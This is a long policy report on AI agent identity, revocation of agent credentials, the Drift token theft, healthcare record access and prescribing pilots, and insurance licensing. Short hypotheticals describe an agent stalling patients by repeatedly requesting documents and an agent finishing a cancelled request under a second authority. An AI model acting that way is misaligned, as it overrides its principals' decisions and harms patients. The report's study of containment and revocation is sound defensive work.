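If the booking agent and three sub-agents each act once every two seconds and a signal stops them all after ten seconds, they can take 20 actions in total. If the signal has to pass from one agent to the next, taking ten seconds each time, the total rises to 50. If the signal stops three agents in ten seconds but never reaches the system the fourth is calling, and the fourth has a new 60-minute token, the total is 1,815, of which the fourth agent takes 1,800.

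The sum also assumes that no agent can renew its token or create new sub-agents after the order, so Northside has to stop issuing credentials first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking one delegation should cancel every delegation below it, and that organisations limit the length of their delegation chains. Another approach is a heartbeat, where a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent keeps sending fresh proof that it is still running with valid authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that this limits how long a sub-agent can outlive its parent if the clocks and keys are reliable.

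### A delivered notice may not stop the agent

A company with many gateways may receive a revocation notice and still fail to act on it at every gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. They then blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver accepted the notice, stored it and reported success, but the notice never reached its gateways. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 went through and changed a file or a database, and the same happened in all 60 repetitions.

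The share was about half because the experimenters had cut off half the gateways, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice. But the sender had no sign that anything was wrong, and no reason to resend the notice, since the receiver had acknowledged it.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live GPT-4.1 mini agent that could choose its next step after each result. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls and the system refused them all. When one path was down, all 344 of the agent's calls got through, and 145 changed something. A company should therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the data shows no further changes.

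### What revocation leaves behind

Revocation blocks only new requests, even when it reaches every gateway. Suppose Northside stops the booking agent just after it has sent the centre a request for a scan. As Zhou and Zhang explain, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted. If the connection failed before the centre replied, Northside won't know whether the booking exists. Sending the request again could create a second booking, so staff have to ask the centre what happened.

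An agent's work can also continue in systems that nobody is monitoring. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside service. The administrator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program stop, but another worker later takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a purchase.

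The proposed remedy is a barrier at each service that could still act on the withdrawn authority. The service refuses anything that depends on that authority and reports what it had accepted before the barrier went up. If a service doesn't report, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to a success. In small software tests, cancelling the task alone or revoking the authority alone didn't stop a scheduled action, but adding the barrier did. The method needs a complete list of the services involved and their cooperation, which a clinic may struggle to get from other companies.

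A similar problem arises when the agent's credential has been exchanged for another. The insurer may have exchanged Northside's token for one of its own, which stays valid until the insurer cancels it. The agent also keeps any data it has already read. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records, which remain in its context after it loses access. To remove such data, Northside would have to stop the program and clear its stored memory, but it still couldn't recall notes already sent to another company.

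Some actions need reversing. Northside can cancel a scan, and a supplier can refund a purchase, but the disclosure of a diagnosis can't be undone. The clinic may also have to honour what the agent agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not always the authority it appears to have. If Northside had presented the agent as authorised, an insurer that dealt with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation could still hold the clinic to the agreement. The clinic and the insurer could settle in advance who bears losses that arise between the revocation and the insurer's notice of it, but they would then need a record of when the notice arrived.

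### An agent with two sources of authority

Cancelling everything below a withdrawn delegation can stop agents that are still needed. Suppose the booking agent and the billing agent have each authorised the document agent to read a patient's knee notes, and the document agent passes some pages to a translation agent. Northside then withdraws the booking agent's delegation. A simple cascade would stop the document and translation agents, although the billing agent still has a valid reason to use them.

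Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right result using a graph in which each link is a delegation. If reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point in graph G, withdrawing link e should stop

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. Here nobody stops, because the path through the billing agent remains. If the insurer's agent depended only on the withdrawn link, it should stop, but a cascade confined to Northside's own systems would miss it.

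If Northside withdraws both delegations at the same time and its software checks each one separately, each check will show that the other delegation still supports the document agent, so the software won't stop any agent. In tests on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

VERA also replayed delegations from 25 test setups built with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another valid source of authority, VERA always let the agent continue, while a simple cascade always stopped it. These results follow from the definition, and the workflows were controlled examples, but the test does show that developers can record enough about delegations to make the calculation.

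The rule fits cases where either source of authority is enough, but it would be wrong for a disclosure that required both a doctor's order and the patient's consent. It is also wrong when someone has stolen the document agent's key, because Northside then needs to stop that agent regardless of its sources of authority.

A surviving agent could also misuse its second source of authority by finishing the cancelled scan request under the billing agent's permission. Zhu and Wang would allow the work to continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to the remaining authority and confirmed that this authority covers it.

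### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. The companies had connected Drift to other services, particularly Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From there they reached Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections. The tokens let them in directly, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot.

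*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the thefts from Salesforce ran from at least 8 to 18 August. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens for Salesforce, along with the refresh tokens that software uses to get new ones. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the stolen tokens.

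The revocation also covered only one of the attackers' routes. On 9 August they had used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

The attackers first logged in to the Salesforce records of Cloudflare, an internet security company, on 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut the connection three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after that. It found 104 of its API tokens in the copied text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

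The copy took three minutes, so a fresh five-minute token would still have been valid when it finished. A limit on the number of actions might not have helped either, since a single bulk request can export a whole set of records. The formula also measures exposure only from the order to stop, which nobody gave until the attackers had finished with Cloudflare. Narrower permissions and an alarm for large exports would probably have protected the company more than faster revocation.

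CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected by early September.

### Legal time limits

Few laws specify how quickly an organisation must end access, and those that do were written for people or certificates. Three examples are eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services; Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies; and a proposed change to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

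| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS, Article 24 | A provider of qualified certificates receives a request to revoke one | Publish the revocation within 24 hours; it takes effect on publication | In force |
| New York's Part 500 | A person with access leaves | End access "promptly" | In force since May 2025 |
| Proposed HIPAA Security Rule | A workforce member's job or other arrangement ends | End access within one hour; tell certain other organisations within 24 hours | Proposed in January 2025; the older rule requires procedures but sets no number of hours |

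These limits are long for software. An agent that acts once every two seconds can take 1,800 actions in an hour and 43,200 in a day. Under eIDAS, a relying party that uses a saved copy of the certificate's status may not learn of a revocation until some time after it is published.

The event that starts each time limit matters even more, and none of the three limits starts when an agent begins to misbehave. Under the HIPAA proposal, dismissing a receptionist would start the one-hour limit for the receptionist's account and any agent that logs in with it. An agent with its own identity isn't a member of the workforce, so the dismissal might not affect its access. The eIDAS limit would apply to an agent only if it used a qualified certificate, such as one for a company's electronic seal. Part 500 also requires companies to review access at least once a year and remove any that is no longer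 needed. These reviews could catch a forgotten agent, but they are far too infrequent to contain a stolen token.

### Cutting off an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent quickly can cause harm too. Northside's booking agent might be stopped after cancelling a patient's old appointment but before making the new one. An agent on a cloud platform might lose access while moving traffic away from a failing data centre, which could leave half the customers connected to machines that no longer work.

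An agent can also lose its authority mid-task without an order to stop, if the task lasts longer than its token. Surapani and colleagues point out that renewing the token during the task doesn't restore the reason for the original permission, and that consent fatigue can lead people to grant broad approvals instead.

How quickly Northside should stop an agent depends on the reason for stopping it. If an attacker may control the agent, every further action is suspect, so the clinic should cut it off at once and accept some unfinished work. If the agent's owner has left, the clinic can refuse new tasks and let the agent complete the bookings it has begun. In both cases, someone needs a list of what was in progress and enough access to finish it by hand. Northside can make this easier by designing tasks with safe stopping points, such as having the agent confirm a new appointment before it cancels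 the old one.

An outage can also disrupt revocation. A gateway that can't reach the authorization server has to refuse every agent or rely on its last saved answer. Refusing every agent could keep an authorized one from a patient's record, while relying on the saved answer could let a revoked agent continue. In their gateway study, Liu and colleagues leave this choice to each application, though they suggest that high-impact work could pause until the gateways confirm a revocation. Northside could set the rule for each kind of action. An agent might use a saved answer to read a patient's allergies for a few more minutes, but not to send records to another company until the gateway could reach the server again.

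## Healthcare: who is acting when an agent opens a record or issues a prescription?

Northside also has to follow HIPAA when it decides whether an agent may keep reading a patient's allergies during an outage. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic patient data, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. The clinic and any vendor that hosts the clinic's agent therefore have duties under the rule, but the agent itself does not.

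### What the Security Rule requires

The rule dates from 2003, but it already mentions software. Four of its requirements bear directly on an agent's identity:

| Requirement | What the rule says | What an agent can do | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Allow access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights" | Hold access rights of its own | How narrow the rights must be for software that chooses its own steps |
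| Unique user identification | "Assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity" | Have its own identifier | Whether an agent is a "user" |
| Audit controls | "Record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data | Leave a log entry for every action | Which details the log must contain |
| Authentication | Verify that "a person or entity seeking access" is the one claimed | Prove that it holds a private key | Whether the clinic must check the agent, the doctor or both |

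The main doubt is whether an AI agent counts as a "user". The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, and HIPAA's definition of a person covers human beings, companies and other entities. The rule mentions software programs in its sentence about access but not in its sentence about identifiers.

If Northside interprets the agent as a user, the agent needs its own identifier, and letting it share a doctor's login breaks the rule. If the agent is only the doctor's tool, as the appeals court said of Perplexity's shopping assistant, the doctor's identifier may be enough. The second interpretation would permit impersonation, so a careful clinic would follow the first.

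In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a revision that would remove some of this doubt by extending the identifier requirement to "technology assets", a term that includes software. The revision would also require multi-factor authentication in most cases. This suits people better than programs, since a program has no fingerprint and may keep its password and key in the same place. The existing wording applies until a final version takes effect.

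### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, argues that the Security Rule's technology-neutral wording covers agents well enough if organisations document how they meet each part of it. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare technology company Commure, and the paper describes how one such company secured nine AI agents. The design has four layers:

- a sandbox that separates each agent from the machine it runs on
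- a proxy that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them
- network rules that let each kind of agent contact only the addresses on its list
- labels in the agent's input that separate verified details, such as who sent a message, from text the agent shouldn't trust.

Maiti calls the last layer the most brittle, because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input. The other three don't depend on the model.

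On 11 March 2026, an AI agent built to audit the others found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 keys in a startup file and a credentials file that other accounts could read. A second had a similar readable file, and the third had a cloud key in its startup file. The company fixed all four problems the same day, but less serious ones remained open on two of the machines. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

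These findings matter for HIPAA because a unique identifier is worth little if other programs can use the agent's key.

The study is weaker evidence for the four-layer design. The abstract presents the design as deployed, but a later section describes it as the target of a migration. The paper reports 90 days of results, but its dated milestones cover about five weeks. Its claim to address nine of 11 known failure patterns is based on matching each pattern to a defence, not on testing. The agents it lists do research, operations and security work, so the paper provides little evidence about an agent that opens charts for a doctor.

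### How a record system admits software

Most American hospitals and clinics keep patient charts in electronic health record systems, which exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). SMART on FHIR, the open standard for connecting other software to these systems, came from SMART Health IT, a team at Boston Children's Hospital. Federal rules require every certified record system to support the standard, according to the team's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

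SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth and offers two main ways for an agent to get access to records. In the first, a person is present. For example, a doctor at Northside opens a patient's chart and starts the agent from there. The record system sends the agent the open patient's ID and a token with scopes such as `patient/Observation.rs`, which lets it read and search that patient's test results. If the agent also requests the identity of the logged-in user, the system identifies the doctor.

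The second way, Backend Services, is for software that runs unattended. The agent signs a short statement with its private key, and the authorization server checks the signature and issues a token that usually lasts five minutes. The token's scopes begin with `system/` and may cover many patients. This authenticates the software well, but no doctor logs in, and the standard token has no field to identify one.

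Patients can use the same standard. Certified record systems have to let a patient send their record to an app of their choice, and SMART Health IT reports that patients are already connecting general-purpose AI assistants this way. The clinic can see which app is calling and limit what it reads, which it cannot do when a patient shares a portal password. But HIPAA usually no longer protects the data once it reaches the patient's chosen app.

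Northside controls access to its own record system, but its agent isn't registered at a hospital across the state. Developers have traditionally registered their software at each hospital separately. UDAP (Unified Data Access Profiles) automates this with digital certificates. The agent's operator gets a certificate from an authority that both sides trust, and the agent presents it to register at a new hospital. The hospital can then check who operates the software without an administrator setting up an account manually.

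The certificate doesn't show why Northside wants the record. HL7, the standards body that maintains FHIR, has a security guide based on UDAP that adds this information. A request between organisations must identify the requesting organisation and give a code for the request's purpose. It can also include the requester's name and identifier, which for an American clinician is a national provider number. Under the guide, the requester doesn't have to be human, but the sender should leave out the identifier if it isn't. An agent can therefore be named, but the field that would distinguish it from another agent with the same name stays empty.

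TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement) connects large health networks across the United States. A clinic joins one network, accepts the shared terms and can then request records from members of the others. A hospital that receives a request trusts it because a chain of contracts binds everyone who handles it, even though the hospital has no direct agreement with the clinic.

### One request for an old knee operation

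Suppose a doctor at Northside wants the notes from a patient's knee operation five years ago at that hospital. The doctor starts the agent from the patient's chart, and the agent finishes the job overnight. The request records different things at each stage:

| Stage | Agent | Clinician | Patient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor starts the agent from the chart | Recorded as an app, usually not as one running copy | Recorded if the app asks for the doctor's identity | Recorded | Absent from the token |
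| Agent continues through Backend Services | Recorded as an app | Lost, unless the clinic's own log links the job to the doctor | Named in each query, not in the login | Absent from the token |
| Agent sends a request using UDAP | The certificate identifies the operator or its software | Included if Northside supplies the name and number | Named in the query | Included as a code |
| Request travels between TEFCA networks | May shrink to the organisation's name | Depends on what Northside supplied | Personal details used to find the right record | Included as a code |
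| Hospital writes its log | Whatever arrived | Whatever arrived | Recorded | Recorded, on Northside's word |

The doctor's identity is most likely to be lost in the second row. Northside can prevent this by storing a job number with the doctor's identity and adding both to the later request. The agent's identity is most likely to be lost near the end, because the hospital may see only that Northside made the request.

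The purpose of a request is more likely to be preserved, and it has legal weight. HIPAA generally requires organisations to disclose only the minimum necessary information, but it exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment. If Northside's agent gives the code for treatment when it is collecting notes for a payment dispute, the hospital may send more than it should. The treatment code is also so broad that it could cover both a request for the knee notes and a request for the patient's psychiatric history.

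*Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a guide from the US government's health IT office, describes standards for identity, authorization and delegation as "still evolving across the ecosystem". It recommends audit logs that tie each AI request to a specific user, agent and organisation. The table shows why the office recommends including all three, since a log could easily identify the organisation but omit the user and agent. The guide also says that health systems and AI vendors may need agreements on how to establish, monitor and revoke trust.

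### Recording what the agent saw

Even a complete access log might not explain an agent's mistake. If the agent told the doctor that the patient had never had knee surgery, an investigator would want to know whether the old notes were missing or the agent had misread them. SMART Health IT points out that a later export shows the chart as it is at the time of export, not as it was when the software ran. Exports can also be slow, taking between 26 and 35 hours for about a thousand patients at three of five sites tested in 2023.

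The team therefore asked the FDA, which regulates medical devices, to encourage developers to keep a record of every use of a generative AI device. Each record would contain:

- the data the software received
- its output
- the versions of the model and prompt
- what the user did with the result.

Hospitals would be able to retrieve these records through their standard interfaces. Manufacturers now usually keep them in their own systems, separate from data on the patient's later outcomes. The audit record in the IETF's AIMS draft omits the model and prompt versions, while SMART Health IT doesn't list the agent's identifier or the user it acted for, so a hospital would need the fields from both.

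SMART Health IT has an interest in recommending standards it created, but its argument about scopes is sound. An agent with read-only scopes can't place an order through that connection, whatever its model outputs, because the record system enforces the limit. The team makes this claim only about that connection. If the same agent can also use the ordinary screens under a doctor's login, it has all of the doctor's powers there.

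Fees could push agents towards users' normal screens or away from them. In February 2026, SMART Health IT asked the government to stop record system vendors from charging more for an authorized agent than for the person it acts for when the agent works through that person's normal interface. That would help small clinics, and vendors could still log the agent separately, but a rule on fees that ignored logging could make impersonation the cheapest option.

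### Permission to write is not permission to prescribe

A record system can also give an agent a scope to create medication orders. This lets the agent write an entry in the chart, but the record system can't authorize the agent to prescribe. A pharmacist needs a prescription from someone whom state law allows to prescribe.

A National Provider Identifier (NPI) on a prescription doesn't prove who issued it, because anyone can look up a doctor's NPI in a public directory. It also doesn't prove that the doctor has a current licence. The NPI is a ten-digit number that the federal government gives to healthcare providers, both individuals and organisations. Insurers use it to process claims, and pharmacies use it to identify prescribers. The company behind an agent may qualify for an organisation's NPI if it provides healthcare, but software can't get an individual's NPI.

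It is safer for the agent to propose an order and the doctor to accept it. SMART Health IT recommends CDS Hooks, a standard it originated, for this. The record system sends patient information to outside software, which returns a suggestion on a card. The doctor can accept or reject the suggestion, and the software can record the choice and the reason. The doctor remains the prescriber as long as they read the card.

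The strictest rules apply to controlled substances, such as opioids and many stimulants. A prescriber must be registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which adds three conditions for signing prescriptions electronically.

An approved organisation must verify the prescriber's identity before it issues the signing credential. Hospitals may do this check for their own prescribers. The credential must use two of three factors: something the prescriber knows, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a physical token separate from the computer. The prescriber must keep sole possession of the token and may not let anyone else use it or the password to sign.

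The DEA lets a prescriber's "agent", meaning a human assistant such as a nurse, enter the details of a prescription. An AI agent could probably fill in the same fields. But only the registered prescriber may sign, so an AI agent that used the doctor's password and token to sign would break the rule even if the doctor had told it to. The signing screen shows prescriptions for one patient at a time, so each approval covers only one patient's prescriptions, and a doctor with forty patients must complete the two-factor check at least forty times.

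For controlled substances, federal law settles who is acting, a question HIPAA leaves open. It is the person who signs the prescription, and delegation does not change that. No equivalent federal signing rule covers other drugs, and Utah has used this gap to test AI prescribing.

### Whose name is on the prescription in Utah

Utah can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test AI. Its first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* has signatures from October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

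A patient proves who they are through an outside identity service and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the details with Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription histories. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days if the answers fit its guidelines, and otherwise refers the case to a physician. The agreement sets an assurance level for the patient's identity but not for the AI's.

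It allows the AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription. It also protects any provider who works for Doctronic and takes part "solely by being the named prescriber", without dealing directly with the patient or another provider. So the prescription goes out in a human clinician's name, and once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, that clinician may never see the request. Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to a physician.

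The named clinician's name mainly fills a space on a form that requires a person. This isn't ordinary impersonation, because the pharmacist knows that software made the decision. It isn't normal delegation either, because the clinician may not have given the AI any instruction about the patient. The state has agreed not to discipline the clinician if they only lend their name, so anyone who wants a decision explained would have to ask Doctronic.

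Nolla Health has a later agreement that goes further, because its AI can start a treatment. Doctronic's AI relies on an earlier decision by a human prescriber, while Nolla's has no such decision to follow. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's system can only choose from approved treatment pathways, using photos of the face and structured clinical data. The two pilots loosen supervision in similar stages:

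| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted prescriptions | Renewals from a list of about 190 common drugs, with no controlled substances | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin, for adults without severe acne |
| Physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews in a stage covering 500 patients |
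| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |
| Length | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more | One year, ending 5 October 2027 |

Doctronic's later stages were still untested in November 2026. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the programme pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment.

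The early safety results therefore come from a setup in which a human checked every decision the AI made. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate in cases where the AI and its supervisors disagreed. The office had only two monthly reports at that point and said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

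### Prescribing without the full record

The Doctronic pilot also shows that an agent can prescribe without reading the patient's full chart. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug in May but may not show that a blood test in June found kidney damage. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to get the full chart, for example through TEFCA.

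The office decided against a strict requirement. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many of the people the pilot is meant to help might have no chart to retrieve. It also noted that pharmacists, emergency departments and telehealth doctors often work without a chart. But it conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because emergency doctors can examine the patient and a full history matters most for long-term illness.

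It recommended that Doctronic encourage each patient to share their chart or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients refuse. It also recommended taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list and screening patients on certain blood thinners for signs of bleeding before every renewal.

If Doctronic did retrieve charts through TEFCA, the hospital might see Doctronic's name and the code for treatment, but not which AI made the request, which version was running or whether a clinician would read the result. The hospital might therefore not know that an AI was using its records to prescribe.

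### Who answers for a bad prescription

Under its agreement with the state, Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with those decisions. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point. The required reports don't specifically include the model version, so they might show physicians agreeing less often after an upgrade without showing the cause.

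Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Once Doctronic receives notice, it loses its protection from the state's licensing rules. But the agreement gives Utah no credential to revoke, so stopping the software is still up to the company.

Patients keep their right to sue, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the first clause and no longer applying the second to AI renewals. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

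A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene in Utah. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves several federal questions open, including whether the system is a medical device and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. The FDA could still decide to intervene, so companies in other states can't treat Utah's pilots as proof that an AI may lawfully prescribe.

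Utah is now drafting a permanent law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft published on 24 November would require an agreement with the state for any AI that acts before a clinician reviews its decision. Review would count as meaningful only if a clinician had enough time to judge each case and did so before the output reached the patient, so checking a sample wouldn't be enough. By that definition, the later stages of both pilots have no meaningful review, and a doctor who clicks through two hundred approvals a week might not provide it either.

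Under the draft, whoever controls an AI system that acts before review would be liable for malpractice as a healthcare provider, regardless of whose name is on the prescription. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any of them. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text doesn't exclude a hospital that only configured the software.

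Hospitals would also have to keep written answers to six questions about every AI tool, including which version is running, who may act on its output and who is legally responsible for it. An agent's identity record could hold most of these answers. The state would enforce this requirement through the hospital's licence, so the hospital would have a strong reason to keep the record up to date.

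## Insurance: can an agent handle a claim or sell a policy under existing licences?

An AI agent can do much of the work of selling a policy or settling a claim, but a person or company has to hold the licence. American insurance law already uses the word "agent" for a licensed seller of policies, also called a producer in most states. Many states require a different licence for adjusters, who investigate losses and work out what the insurer should pay.

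### Who needs a licence

Most states base their rules for producers on a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. The model law requires a licence for any person who sells, solicits or negotiates insurance. It defines a person as an individual or a business entity, so software can't apply for a licence. A business must name a licensed individual who is responsible for its compliance.

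Texas requires a licence for a broad range of insurance work, including receiving an application, inspecting a risk and collecting a premium, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a bulletin to the companies it regulates. Only a licensed adjuster may investigate losses or supervise the handling of claims. The department expects companies to obey these laws when they use AI, but doesn't explain whether an AI agent that takes an application is doing the licensed work itself or is a tool of the licence holder. The second reading is more plausible, because insurers have sold policies through websites for years without the websites being licensed.

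States differ more in how they license adjusters. Some license insurers' own claims staff, some license only independent adjusters, and some license neither. The same AI agent might therefore need a licensed adjuster to take responsibility for its work on a claim in one state but not in another.

In the European Union, the Insurance Distribution Directive requires intermediaries, whether people or companies, to register. A price comparison site counts as distribution if customers can buy a policy through it, even indirectly, so the company behind an AI shopping assistant might have to register. The directive excludes claims handling for an insurer, so there is no EU-wide adjuster's licence, although a member state may have its own.

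A login identifies a program to the insurer's computers but doesn't replace a licence, which gives a regulator someone to discipline and covers only certain states and kinds of insurance. American producers have a National Producer Number, but anyone can look it up, so an AI agent proves no more by quoting one than by quoting a doctor's NPI.

An insurer could connect an agent's identity to a licence by naming a licensed adjuster as the agent's owner of record and limiting the agent to the states and claims that the licence covers. The insurer would also have to monitor the licence for changes. If Florida suspended the adjuster, the agent should stop handling Florida claims that day, but its certificate and tokens would remain valid until someone at the insurer revoked them.

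### Laws that let software settle a claim

Several states already allow software to decide claims on insured phones, tablets and similar devices. Florida passed its law in 2012. The Florida Statutes' *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2023) describe an "automated claims adjudication system" that collects the details, calculates the payment and gives the claim its "final resolution". The law sets these conditions:

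- only a licensed independent adjuster, a licensed agent or someone under their supervision may use the system
- the system must follow the state's rules on paying claims
- a licensed independent adjuster who is an officer of a licensed company must certify it.

The licensing exemption applies only to people. An employee who types claim details into the system needs no licence if their supervisor holds one and oversees no more than 25 such employees. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Portable electronics insurance claims* (2023) sets the same limit. Utah's law, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires certification. Under the North Carolina General Statutes, the exempt employee may not exercise any discretion over the outcome of the claim.

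An AI agent fits neither role well. If it replaces the employee, the exemption doesn't cover it, because the exemption is for an "individual". A limit of 25 people also means little for software that can run as thousands of copies. If the agent replaces the adjudication system, it has to be "preprogrammed", and a system that chooses its own steps arguably isn't. The certifying officer would also be vouching for a system that a vendor could change at short notice.

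An insurer could avoid most of these problems by letting the agent talk to the customer and having a fixed program make the decision. The laws show that legislators will accept a final decision by software if a licence holder is responsible for it. But these laws cover cheap items and simple facts, so they are weak support for letting an agent decide how much a neck injury claim is worth.

### Approving care and refusing it

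Health insurance rules often let software approve treatment but not refuse it. If Northside requests prior authorization for a knee MRI, the insurer's agent might be able to approve it immediately. In Texas, the agent could not refuse it. The Texas Department of Insurance notes that state law forbids using AI to make an adverse determination, which is broadly a decision that care isn't medically necessary or appropriate.

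Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health programme for older people, a physician or other suitable professional must review such a denial before the plan issues it.

An insurer can build this rule into the agent's scope by letting it approve requests or refer them to a clinician, but not deny them. The clinician then issues any denial under their own login. If the agent used that login, the insurer couldn't prove that it had followed the law. The insurers that the OpenID Foundation describes, whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, would have this problem with any decision that requires a licensed person.

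Separate logins still don't prove that the clinician read the file. An agent with no power to deny could keep a patient waiting by repeatedly requesting documents, which is presumably why California's law covers delay.

Texas goes further for other kinds of insurance. When a company uses AI to make a "consequential decision", the Texas Department of Insurance expects a person to review and approve it before the company acts. The department's bulletin doesn't define the term, so an insurer that let an agent pay small claims without human review would have to judge whether a payment counts. EU data protection law usually gives the customer a right to have a person reconsider a significant decision after software has made it alone.

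### A motor claim with five parties

Claims get harder to handle when several companies each send an AI agent. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, Glover's member report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, works through a hypothetical motor claim of this kind. The foundation is an industry group that develops identity standards.

Suppose a driver damages their car and hurts their neck, which Northside treats. The driver's agent files the claim with photographs. The insurer's agent checks the driver's identity, confirms that the policy is in force and decides whether the claim needs a human. It asks garages for estimates and Northside for treatment notes and a bill. If the cost passes an agreed threshold, it notifies the reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. A payment agent then sends the money.

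| Handover | What the sender must prove | What could prove it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's agent to insurer | The driver sent it, and it may report the claim or also settle it | The driver's login with OAuth consent; in the EU, a personal identity wallet | Standard permissions that separate reporting from settling |
| Insurer's agent to garage | The insurer wants the repair and will pay up to a limit | A vLEI for the insurer, and its contract with the garage | Proof of this agent's spending limit that the garage can check |
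| Garage's agent to insurer | The garage has a licence and insurance, and stands by its price | A signed proof of insurance, where the garage's insurer issues one | Digital proof of the licence, and of the agent's power to agree a price |
| Northside's agent to insurer | Northside treated the driver and may share these notes | A UDAP certificate for Northside, and a release signed by the driver | A release that software can match to the neck notes |
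| Insurer's agent to reinsurer | The contract covers the loss, and someone with authority approved it | A vLEI for the insurer, and the reinsurance contract | Evidence of the approval that the reinsurer can check itself |
| Claims agent to payment agent | The insurer approved this payee and this amount | An internal access token | A link to the licensed adjuster, where the state requires one |

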